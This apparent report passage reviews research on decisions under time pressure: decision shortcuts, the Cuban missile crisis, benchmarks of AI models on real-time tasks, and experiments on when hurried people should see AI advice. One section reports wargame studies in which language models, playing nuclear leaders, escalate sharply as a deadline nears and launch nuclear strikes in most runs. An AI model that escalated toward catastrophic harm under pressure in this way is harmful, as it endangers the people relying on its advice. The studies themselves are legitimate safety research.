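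Staw and colleagues built their theory largely from other people's studies, so it is more a prediction about organisations in crisis than a measurement of them. Still, it is a reason to have someone outside the inner group ask whether the crisis is really the one everyone has prepared for.

### Which corners to cut

When there is no familiar pattern and too little time for a full comparison, people have to leave something out. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), used computer simulations to find out which omissions reduce accuracy least. They counted the small mental steps that each decision method needs, such as reading a number or comparing two, and stopped some runs after a fixed number of steps.

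The full method of choosing takes one option at a time, multiplies its score on each criterion by that criterion's importance, and adds up the results. One shortcut, the lexicographic rule, picks the option that is best on the most important criterion. Another, elimination by aspects, takes the criteria in order of importance and discards every option that falls below a minimum on each one. Under time limits, several shortcuts chose more accurately than an interrupted version of the full method, but no single shortcut was best in every situation.

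Suppose, for example, that the mayor's staff must choose one of four shelters using four criteria, such as capacity and distance. Checking one shelter on one criterion takes a minute. The scores are unrelated, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, so a shelter picked without any checks has an expected overall rating of 50.

| What the staff check | Minutes | Expected rating if the criteria count for 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% | Expected rating if all criteria count equally |
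|---|---|---|---|
| All four criteria for two shelters | 8 | 60 | 58 |
| The top criterion for all four shelters | 4 | 65 | 58 |
| The top two criteria for all four shelters | 8 | 66 | 61 |
| Everything | 16 | 67 | 65 |

If the staff have eight minutes, they do better to check every shelter on two criteria than to examine two shelters completely. If one criterion matters much more than the rest, they can get most of the benefit of sixteen minutes in four. An analyst who expects an interruption should therefore start with the most important criterion and apply it to every option, including the default outcome. Before comparing shelters this way, the staff should rule out any that fail an essential requirement, because the shelter with the most beds may be in the flood zone.

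Payne and colleagues also watched people make such choices under time pressure. When time was very short, participants worked faster, looked at less of the information and tended to compare options one criterion at a time instead of assessing one option at a time. This suggests that people often shorten an analysis sensibly without being told to. However, the simulations started with a complete list of options, and in a real crisis the best option may not be on the list at first.

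### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He had no fixed deadline, but waiting brought more missiles closer to readiness and made a leak to the press more likely. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, later called the Executive Committee or ExComm, and kept the discovery from the public for six days.

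On the first day, Kennedy and his advisers talked mostly about bombing. Kennedy said that the United States would certainly take out the missiles, and the question seemed to be how many other targets to hit. That evening the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, raised the idea of a blockade. Over the next few days, the air strike began to look worse. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and the bombs would kill Soviet soldiers, which might lead Moscow to retaliate against Berlin. Some advisers said that an attack without warning would be too much like Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor.

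A blockade would not remove the missiles already in Cuba, and crews could finish preparing them while it lasted. But it had option value, because Kennedy could still order an air strike later, and a strike could not be undone. It also gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to reconsider. Kennedy's advisers never reached agreement, since the military chiefs still wanted to bomb. He chose the blockade on 20 October and announced it two days later, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. In a television interview that December, Kennedy said that if he and his advisers had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, they would probably have chosen less prudently.

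On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. The danger continued because the two governments argued for weeks about Soviet bombers and inspections in Cuba, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*.

Janis treated the Cuban Missile Crisis as a model of good group decision-making, a view that Qureshi (2026) revisits in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that the psychologist Clark McCauley saw two decisions in the crisis. He argued that the group quickly settled on a tough military response, which was groupthink, and only then considered carefully what form it should take. On this reading, the days of discussion improved the choice of means but did little to test whether the United States needed to use force at all. Philip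 Tetlock and colleagues later compared ten cases with ideal patterns of group behaviour and again classed the missile crisis as vigilant (Esser, 1998).

Historians also dispute how much of the credit belongs to the discussion. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the first accounts showed a heroic president forcing the Soviets to back down, and officials' later memoirs also claimed victory. Both gave the public a poor understanding of the bargain that helped end the crisis, in which Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, presents himself in his memoir as an early opponent of the air strike, but on the secret recordings of the first day he wonders aloud about a pretext for invading.

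Dobbs, in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, objects that many accounts focus on the "rational actors" and overlook the irrational ones. Much of the danger arose outside the room where Kennedy's advisers met. On 27 October an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and Soviet air defences shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's approval. The advisers also did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they could have used against an American invasion force.

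## What current AI models do when time is short

While Kennedy's advisers talked, new photographs and messages kept reaching them, and work on the missile sites went on. An AI model's task is usually easier, because the question stays the same while the model thinks for as long as its settings allow. Developers also train most models this way, on coding and mathematics problems that stay the same however long the model takes. An assistant with a deadline may therefore think for too long. The deadline might also change what it recommends, and that risk needs separate tests.

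### Tasks that do not wait

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 50 tasks in which things change while the model thinks. Thirty tasks took place on imitation websites, where a model might have to win a live auction for no more than $3,600. The other twenty were games, such as steering a snake to five apples. A new screenshot was available every second, but a model that was still thinking missed it. GPT-6 Astra had the best single run, completing 44% of the tasks. It succeeded on all three attempts at only 36% of the 50 tasks.

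A late answer can come from long thinking or from a slow server. To separate the two, Tang and colleagues ran six of the models on three clocks. The first ran the task in real time while the model prepared its reply. The second paused the task while the model thought. The third advanced the task by one second for every 64 tokens (short pieces of text) the model wrote, including those in its reasoning. A model that wrote 640 tokens before clicking therefore clicked ten seconds late, however fast its hardware was.

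| Clock | Claude Opus 5, low effort | Claude Opus 5, high effort | Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused while the model thinks | 62% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| One second per 64 tokens | 44% | 30% | 54% | 34% |
| Real time | 18% | 14% | 28% | 24% |

With the clock paused and reasoning effort set high, each model completed 70% of the tasks, so they could usually work out what to do. In real time, they completed only 14% and 24%. Slow servers explain only part of the drop, because both models also did much worse on the token clock, where server speed makes no difference.

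High effort helped all six models when thinking took no time. On the token clock, it lowered Claude Opus 5's score but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. Nine models ran at both settings in real time, three times each. On average, six of them did worse at high effort, and the other three gained less than 1.5 percentage points. A user who turns up the effort to get better advice may well get a worse result if the situation is changing quickly.

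OpenAI Decisions picks from a list of options in about a second, but it completed fewer than one task in ten. Barazandeh and colleagues compared four models on simulated laboratory decisions and found that the best choice of model depends on the deadline. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most valuable answers when delay didn't matter. With a limit of 2.1 seconds, most of its answers came too late, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, answering without thinking first, delivered about six times as much value.

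Tang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to sort the failed attempts by main cause. Of the 2,326 it could label, 19% failed because the model thought for too long, 13% because it acted when it should have waited or the reverse, and 9% because it relied on an outdated view of the task. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the ten-second limit for a move, then repeatedly checked the coordinates and took 12.5 seconds. On a booking site, GPT-5.6 Sol closed two cancelled cruises. An update reopened one of them, but the model moved on without closing it again, so the cancelled cruise stayed on sale.

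The 27 people Tang and colleagues recruited online completed 72% of the games, compared with 31.7% for the best model, but only 7.3% of the web tasks, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. In the games, people acted about every 0.9 seconds, much faster than the models. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to understand the unfamiliar rules of the web tasks, although participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting. None of them had trained for these tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how an experienced emergency dispatcher would do.

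### Telling a model to hurry

Telling a model how much time it has seems to have little effect. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that adding urgent wording to test questions shortened answers by about 11% on an easy science test, 8% on school mathematics and 5.5% on very hard science questions. Someone who has one minute instead of ten needs a much larger reduction.

For some decisions, Barazandeh and colleagues told two Claude models the real deadline instead of a standard 60 seconds. The value the models delivered in time changed by at most 0.02 points, where accepting a good sample earns one point. The study could not rule out a somewhat larger effect.

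In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), AI agents negotiated with each other under a time limit. Some were told the limit only once, at the start, others saw a countdown at every turn, and a third group saw only a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. The agents with the reminder closed the most deals, and those told the limit once closed the fewest. The reminder did not include the time left, so the agents with the countdown had more information but closed fewer deals. They seem to have had trouble using the number of seconds left to adjust their behaviour. If so, it is probably better to tell an assistant what to do differently, such as giving a provisional recommendation before any further checks, than to tell it that 90 seconds remain.

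### Fast and slow thinking side by side

Another approach leaves the models as they are and changes how they work together. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that move on after a fixed number of tokens. If the agent has not chosen a move by then, the game makes a default one. The paper's agent design, AgileThinker, runs two language models at once. The slow model reasons continuously about the longer-term plan. Near the end of each step, the fast model reads the current state of the game and the slow model's unfinished reasoning, then picks a move.

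In a game of Snake, the fast model alone steered towards the nearest apple and trapped the snake. The slow model alone detected the trap, but it was still reasoning about an earlier position, and the snake ran into a wall. AgileThinker used the slow model's warning in time to steer towards a safer apple.

Wen and colleagues scored each agent from 0 to 1. As the games became harder, the fast model's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. When they cut the time for each step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the slow model's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. With plenty of time, the slow model alone did as well as AgileThinker.

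Wen and colleagues also tried cutting the slow model off at a fixed length. It scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the fast model, because the interrupted reasoning usually contained no move. A reasoning model is therefore not automatically an anytime algorithm of the kind Dean and Boddy described, which has a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it. The user has to ask for early answers or run a faster model alongside it.

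A user can do something similar with a single model by asking for a quick answer and a considered one at once, and using the considered one if it arrives in time. Barazandeh and colleagues tested this rule on recorded answers. It beat the better of the two modes by only 0.008 points per decision on average, and cost 1.78 times as much as the considered answer alone. The gain was largest at the shortest deadlines, when the considered answer was often late. The extra cost hardly matters for a mayor with one decision to make.

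Muppidi and colleagues trained a small network to choose how long a game-playing program should plan, while quick reflex moves kept the game going. It raised scores by 65% in Tetris and by about 10% in Pac-Man and Snake, compared with the best fixed planning time. The network learned to react at once when a ghost was close in Pac-Man, and to plan longer when the Tetris board was crowded. The planning programs searched through possible moves and were not language models. Their answers improved predictably with time, so choosing how long to run them was easier than it would be for an assistant writing about an evacuation.

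### Learning with the clock running

A model trained where thinking takes no time has no reason to learn to think less. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Engagement Process* with a very simple learning program that could choose among five levels of thinking. Higher levels succeeded more often but took longer. One copy, trained where thinking took no time, came to choose the deepest level in 94% of episodes. When Li and colleagues then made thinking take time, this copy missed the deadline in 79% of episodes and succeeded in 16%. A second copy, trained where thinking did take time, used the deepest level in only 21% of episodes, never missed the deadline, and succeeded in 47%.

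The program was only a table of numbers, so the 79% is not an estimate of how often a language model would be late. But the first copy learned correctly from its training that the deepest level of thinking is always best when thinking longer carries no penalty. Developers who reward a language model only for correct answers teach it much the same thing.

Li and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on hard mathematics problems, rewarding it only when an answer was both correct and within a stated length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, 73% of its answers met both conditions, compared with 28% for a version rewarded only for correctness. That version was only slightly more accurate when length was ignored.

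Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained an even smaller model on versions of the games Frogger and Snake that kept running while it reasoned. The model received new observations mid-reasoning, and the games gradually sped up during training. When they then cut the time for each step from 400 tokens to 50, the model lost 18% of its reward on familiar kinds of task, while one trained on games that paused lost at least 97%.

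On kinds of task new to it, the model earned an average of 83% of the reward, 55 percentage points more than the best agent whose reasoning had not been trained in real time. A version of AgileThinker earned 18%. It ran two copies of a model trained on games that waited for the player to act, but running them in parallel did not make up for the difference in training.

All three parts of the method helped in Snake. At the fastest speed, a model trained on games that waited for its moves scored 0.02. Training in real time raised the score to 0.55, adding the mid-reasoning observations raised it to 0.60, and increasing the speed gradually raised it to 0.85. These gains are large, but they come from two simple games and a model far smaller than the assistants officials are likely to use.

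### From seconds to hours

The mayor in the hurricane example has four hours, so it doesn't matter whether an answer takes ten seconds or twelve. A low score on Realtime-Bench therefore does not mean that a model gives bad advice about evacuations. The games also have clear winners, which makes them easier to score than policy advice, and a model can practise them thousands of times. The web tasks are somewhat closer to an official's work because they involve detailed written rules, and GPT-6 Astra did much better on these tasks than on the games.

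The mistake most likely to carry over is relying on outdated information. Suppose the assistant starts a long report at 4:30 p.m. using the 2 p.m. forecast, and a new forecast at 5 p.m. shows that the storm has changed course. If the assistant takes in new information only after finishing, the mayor will receive a careful analysis based on the old forecast.

Li and colleagues tested a similar situation, in which an assistant wrote a long work document while urgent emails arrived. When it checked its inbox only between parts of the document, it missed the deadlines for 53% of the emails. Regular checks reduced this to 44%, and letting each email interrupt the writing reduced it to 31%. The interruptions hardly affected the document. All three arrangements used the same language model to judge the emails, so the gain came from how the researchers connected it to the inbox. A town's technical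 staff could make the same kind of change without waiting for a better model.

A crisis can also slow the assistant down, because many people may be using it at once. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small model on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of considered answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79% to 1.4%, while quick answers still arrived on time. These figures don't apply directly to large commercial services, which have far more hardware. But an office that has timed its assistant on a quiet day will probably get slower answers during a hurricane.

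### A nuclear crisis with a last turn

Mentioning a deadline in a question may change a model's answer even when the answer arrives in time. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and chose their actual one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Occasionally, a simulated accident escalated a nuclear action beyond what the player had chosen.

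Payne ran 21 games. Nine were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline in the scenario. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The actions the models chose suggest that the deadline affected GPT-5.2 much more than Claude, although their win rates shifted by about the same amount in opposite directions. On Payne's scale, battlefield use of nuclear weapons starts at 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. GPT-5.2's highest action in a typical game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, while Claude's stayed at about 850. Claude seems to have lost more often under a deadline mainly because GPT-5.2 played differently. Claude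 won all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline.

GPT-5.2 could escalate suddenly as time ran out. In a game about the survival of a regime, it mostly showed restraint for 18 turns. On the 19th and last turn, it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which an accident turned into all-out war. Six turns earlier, it had warned in its written reasoning that "time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in any game. Gemini did so once, also in a game with a deadline.

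GPT-5.2's opponents predicted its behaviour from its earlier restraint, and several were badly wrong at the end. An official who tests an assistant only on cases with plenty of time could make the same mistake. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time frame as well as the scenario.

### What else could explain the change

The sample is small. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models. If the deadline made no difference and those wins fell at random, all six would have come in deadline games about 3% of the time. That is suggestive, but Payne's design had many possible patterns to notice, and the games between Claude and GPT-5.2 count towards both models' records.

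A bigger problem is that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. Many open-ended games were about alliances or a shift of power between states, while the deadline games included threats to a regime's survival and fear of a first strike. A leader who is about to be overthrown has reason to take risks with or without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario, but thinks the deadline is the more likely explanation because each model behaved so consistently across scenarios.

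The deadline was also just a last turn, after which the side that was ahead won, and it did not shorten anyone's thinking. A player that is behind on the last turn has nothing left to lose within the game, so a desperate gamble can be good play. In a real crisis, people have to live with the results after the deadline. A model may still give advice suited to the game when an official asks about a real crisis, but Payne's results cannot show whether it would.

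The models in Payne's games are out of date. By late 2026, Tang and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which may not behave the same way. Payne's work is still useful for identifying the possibility that the same model can be restrained without a deadline and aggressive with one.

A better test would change only the deadline. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used this kind of design to study language. Each model received the same scripted history of nine rounds and decided only the tenth, and Touchent ran every version 30 times. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. A researcher could adapt this design to deadlines by keeping the history and stakes the same and changing only whether the tenth round is the last.

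Touchent's game always ended after the tenth round, and GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version, even when it was already winning. This resembles its behaviour in Payne's deadline games. But launching carried no risk in Touchent's game, and no version continued past the tenth round, so the results don't show how much the ending mattered.

### Asking with and without the deadline

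An official's staff can test their own AI assistant by giving it the same case with and without the deadline and comparing the advice.

Anyone testing whether time pressure changes a model's advice has to be careful about what they remove. Without the mayor's 6 p.m. limit, the best advice may be different, because waiting becomes safer. One solution is to keep the limit in both versions and change only how soon the mayor wants the answer, such as within ten minutes in one and within two hours in the other, which is still well before six. The facts and the options are then the same, so a different recommendation is a warning sign.

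If the staff do remove the limit itself, they should ask for the assistant's estimates as well as its recommendation. A deadline can change which options are available and how harmful it is to wait, but it doesn't change the chance of flooding. If the assistant puts that chance at 25% without the deadline and 45% with it, the deadline has affected an estimate it shouldn't affect. This would change the decision only if the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the mayor's 10% action threshold, as 7% and 25% would.

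Each version needs a new conversation. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a test of how strongly seven models preferred a small reward soon to a larger one later. The standard formula for this preference is:

value today = amount ÷ (1 + k × days of delay)

A higher discount rate, k, means less patience. At a k of 0.001, which is within the models' normal range, $100 in 100 days is worth about $91 today. Wording that put the models under pressure multiplied k by 2.8 in a new conversation, which would reduce the $91 to $78, and by 12.6 in a follow-up to the same questions, which would reduce it to $44. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a model takes a repeated question as a request for a different answer. An official who gets advice and then types "what if we only have ten minutes?" may therefore get a different answer mainly because they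 asked again rather than because of the deadline.

One run of each version is not enough, because models can answer the same question differently each time. In one of Touchent's English versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs, so two runs of that same version would disagree 48% of the time. Ten runs of each version give a much better estimate of the deadline's effect. If the assistant recommends evacuation in nine of ten runs with the deadline and three of ten without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in only about one in fifty comparisons. A result of six against four is very weak evidence of an effect, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. The staff should use the same model and reasoning effort throughout, and alternate between the versions in case the provider changes something during the test.

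A difference between the hurried and unhurried answers does not show which advice is better. GPT-5.2 was more restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all of those games to the other models. The mayor's staff can learn more by reading the reasons and looking for anything that appears in only one set of answers. In the version where Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning used moral language and 11 of the 17 whose reasoning did not. The staff might find that nearly all the unhurried answers mention the frail hospital patients and hardly any of the hurried ones do. They can then mention the patients in the question and ask again.

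## When AI advice should reach people who are in a hurry

Even if the mayor's assistant gives sound advice whether or not a deadline is close, the staff still have to choose when to look at it. They could ask for a recommendation at 2 p.m., before reading anything, or form their own view first and use the assistant as a check. Asking first saves time, but people who start from someone else's answer may not think much beyond it. Experiments suggest that the better order depends on how much time people have.

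### A reasoned decision in 10 or 30 minutes

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play members of a city council. A company had polluted the town's water and offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, including a government brochure on the chemical, a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet. Some of the documents were irrelevant or untrustworthy. Each participant had to write an essay explaining whether the city should accept the offer.

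Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available for the first third of the time, for the last third, throughout, or never. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness. They lost points for invented facts, writing errors and repetition. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could from memory.

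| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 10 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot early scored 1.94 points more than those who had it late, or about two thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). Their lead over people with no chatbot was about half as large and could be chance. With 30 minutes, the order reversed and those who started alone scored about a point higher, but no two groups differed by enough to rule out chance. The evidence is strongest for the reversal itself, because a change this large in the effect of timing would arise by chance in fewer than one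 in a thousand experiments.

Twenty extra minutes added 3.0 points for people who never had the chatbot and 3.9 for those who had it late, but only 0.7 for those who had it early. The early and late groups both worked alone for 20 minutes, the early group after losing the chatbot and the late group before getting it, so the difference came from the order. With 30 minutes, people with constant access opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without the chatbot. Zhi and colleagues think people anchored on the chatbot's first replies, giving too much weight to what they had seen first.

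Recall matters to an official who will have to defend the decision. With 10 minutes, people remembered about two documents with or without the chatbot. With 30 minutes, people who worked without it remembered about three, while those with constant access still remembered two.

When there was plenty of time, late access also made essays more balanced. People who worked entirely alone tended to write one-sided essays, while those who could consult the chatbot at the end made about as many arguments but divided them more evenly between the two sides. Eight of them had argued only against the offer and then added about two arguments for it. When the limit was 10 minutes, late access began with 3 minutes 20 seconds left, and 38% of the people given it made little or no use of it.

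The score counts arguments and does not measure whether anyone decided correctly. The chatbot also ran on GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. A better model might help hurried people more, but it could also make them less likely to open the documents.

In a pilot without a time limit, the task took people 20 minutes on average. The 10-minute limit was therefore half the time they needed, and the 30-minute limit was one and a half times as long as they needed. By that measure, staff who need an hour to read the flood plans are not in a hurry at 2 p.m., but they are at 5:30. Zhi and colleagues tested no limits between 10 and 30 minutes, so the point at which asking first becomes better is unknown. They also tested only people working alone, whereas an office could have one official read the plans without the assistant while another starts with its summary.

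### Before or after the person's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) is a useful comparison because its task, unlike an essay, has a best answer. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each case was a logic puzzle in which they used symptoms and rules to choose a medicine. The best medicine earned a full mark and the second-best earned half a mark. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

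In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one suggesting a minute for each puzzle. The table gives accuracy, average time per puzzle, and over-reliance, which is how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

| When the recommendation appeared | Without timers | With timers |
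|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% accurate, 86 seconds | 51% accurate, 44 seconds |
| Before the person answered | 77% accurate, 76 seconds, 41% over-reliance | 74% accurate, 41 seconds, 59% over-reliance |
| After a first answer | 79% accurate, 79 seconds, 36% over-reliance | 76% accurate, 55 seconds, 44% over-reliance |

Whether people saw the recommendation before or after answering made no clear difference without timers. With timers, seeing it first saved 14 seconds per puzzle with no measurable loss of accuracy, although people followed more bad advice. At these rates, a person would earn about 22 marks in 20 minutes by seeing the recommendation first and about 17 by answering first. An emergency dispatcher who sorts hundreds of calls might well accept that trade-off. The mayor has only one evacuation to decide, so saving 14 seconds would hardly help.

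The danger of over-reliance depends on how often the advice is bad. In this experiment it was bad 40% of the time, so raising over-reliance from 44% to 59% meant about six more bad answers per hundred puzzles. With an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, the same increase would mean fewer than one extra bad answer per hundred. People would probably trust the better assistant more, though, so the real number could be higher.

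Swaroop and colleagues had earlier run a version in which 159 people alternated between working with and without timers. Over-reliance on recommendations shown first rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be due to chance. After working with a timer, people kept working quickly when it was removed. An official who has just spent an hour on urgent calls may likewise rush a decision that could wait until morning.

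Asking people to answer first has a disadvantage even when nobody is in a hurry. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In some versions, people saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it, or only if it contradicted their own. These arrangements could reduce over-reliance, but people also ignored more correct advice, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

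### People who follow advice too readily

Users differ widely in ways that don't show up in averages. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into halves by how often they followed bad advice. On hard puzzles with timers, the half that followed it more often were 55% accurate when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The other half were about equally accurate either way, and faster when they saw the recommendation first. This analysis was exploratory, but over-reliance was fairly stable, since a person's over-reliance in the first ten minutes predicted it in the next ten.

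In a follow-up, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) looked for a quick way to identify such people. They planted wrong recommendations among the puzzles. Two were enough to put 92% of people in the correct half, and personality questions did not improve the classification.

The researchers then hid the AI's recommendation from over-reliant users whenever the AI was uncertain, and these users became more accurate. The experiment made this easier than it would be in practice, because they treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong. A real assistant is sometimes confident and wrong, and hiding only uncertain advice would not protect people in those cases.

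A town could still use the planted questions by giving each member of staff, on a quiet day, two easy cases with a wrong recommendation attached. In a real emergency, anyone who accepted both recommendations should probably write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, if there is time. Swaroop and colleagues expect the habit of accepting wrong advice to vary with the task, so the practice cases should resemble the real work.

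### Which part of the decision is rushed

When people answer first and then see advice, they can run short of time while studying the problem or while making the final decision. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied these two times separately. The effect of less study time depended on the task. People generally kept their first answers, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision.

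People who run out of time may keep the answer they already have, which would explain both this result and the seemingly contradictory one from the alien experiment, in which hurried people followed the AI more. If the recommendation came first, that answer is often the AI's, and if they answered first, it is their own. The explanation fits imperfectly, because over-reliance in the alien experiment also rose slightly when people answered first.

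People who use an assistant as a final check therefore need to set aside time for it. If the mayor's staff have 20 minutes and want to form their own view first, they should stop after perhaps 12 and spend the rest comparing their view with the assistant's. If only five minutes remain, a late check would probably achieve little, so they should look at the recommendation at once.

### Pathologists, soldiers and managers

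In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone, then repeated the task with AI help two weeks later. Both times, they had a time limit on half the images. The AI made their estimates more accurate and offset some of the harm from hurrying, though practice may explain part of the improvement because the session with AI always came second. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon an estimate they had got right alone.

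Time pressure made the errors resulting from these reversals larger but did not make the reversals more common. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that how closely pathologists followed the AI in this kind of task, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it), rose from an average of 0.49 without a time limit to 0.55 with one. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced experts depended on the AI less.

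*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from 36 Belgian cadets and officers who played drone operators. They had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with civilians nearby. The type of scenario strongly affected how often they attacked, but the study reports no such effect from the time limit or the AI.

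Participants felt less responsible with AI help, rating their responsibility at 69, compared with 75 without it, on a scale from −100 to 100. A 4-second limit lowered the rating from 73 to 71. Both changes were small, but they occurred even though a human made every decision.

*Split-Second Decisions* describes a similar drone experiment in which some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants followed wrong suggestions more often than they made the same mistakes unaided, but time pressure did not increase this effect. That conflicts with the results from the alien puzzles, where timers raised over-reliance from 41% to 59%.

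The time needed to check the advice may explain the conflict. A person can reject an obviously wrong order to attack within four seconds, whereas finding out that a medicine is only second-best means working through the rules. A result described by Salatino and colleagues also fits this explanation. When Tatasciore and Loft asked people to assign unmanned vehicles to missions with automated advice, people caught fewer of its errors with 12 seconds than with 25. But none of these experiments varied only how long the advice took to check, so this explanation needs its own test.

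Some advice can't be checked before the deadline, such as a prediction about which business will succeed. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people with experience in strategy decisions watched pitches for two startups and picked the one they expected to do better. Some had only three minutes per startup, including the time to watch the video, and some could use a chatbot.

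With the time limit, 54% of people without the chatbot and 65% of those with it picked the startup that had succeeded. This difference could be due to chance, because with groups of this size the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 25. People also judged only one pair of startups, so the result is weak evidence about strategic judgement in general.

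The chatbot's effects on people's thinking were clearer. It led them to consider more kinds of factors, such as costs and competitors as well as customers, but they felt more overloaded and remembered fewer of their own points. The time limit alone raised their average rating of time pressure from 2.1 to 4.3, and the chatbot raised it to 5.6. A chat window gives a hurried person more to read and also requires them to think of the questions.

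Of these participants, the pathologists and soldiers are the most like emergency staff, but they judged stored images and fictional attacks. An emergency room also has interruptions, colleagues who disagree and a patient who may be getting worse. A hospital could learn how far the results apply there by recording when the advice appeared, what the doctor thought before seeing it and what the doctor finally did.

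### One screen for an urgent decision

In the last hour before a deadline, the mayor needs four things from the assistant: its recommendation, how settled that recommendation is, what would change it, and the last safe moment to decide. These should fit on one screen, so that nobody has to scroll or ask follow-up questions. If the staff have time to form their own view, the screen can hide the recommendation until they have entered that view.

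Researchers have tested something close to the second item. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that when users saw the AI's confidence level, they followed its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But confidence differs from convergence, because an assistant can be unsure about the flood even when its advice has settled.

| Item | What the mayor might see at 5:15 p.m. | What the experiments above tested |
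|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Order the evacuation now. | Yes, under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues found that showing it first saved time but increased over-reliance. |
| How settled it is | The chance of flooding is between 15% and 40%. Evacuating is better at anything above 10%. | In part. *Engaging with AI* covers confidence levels. |
| What would change it | A call from the forecasters to say that the storm has turned out to sea. | Not included. |
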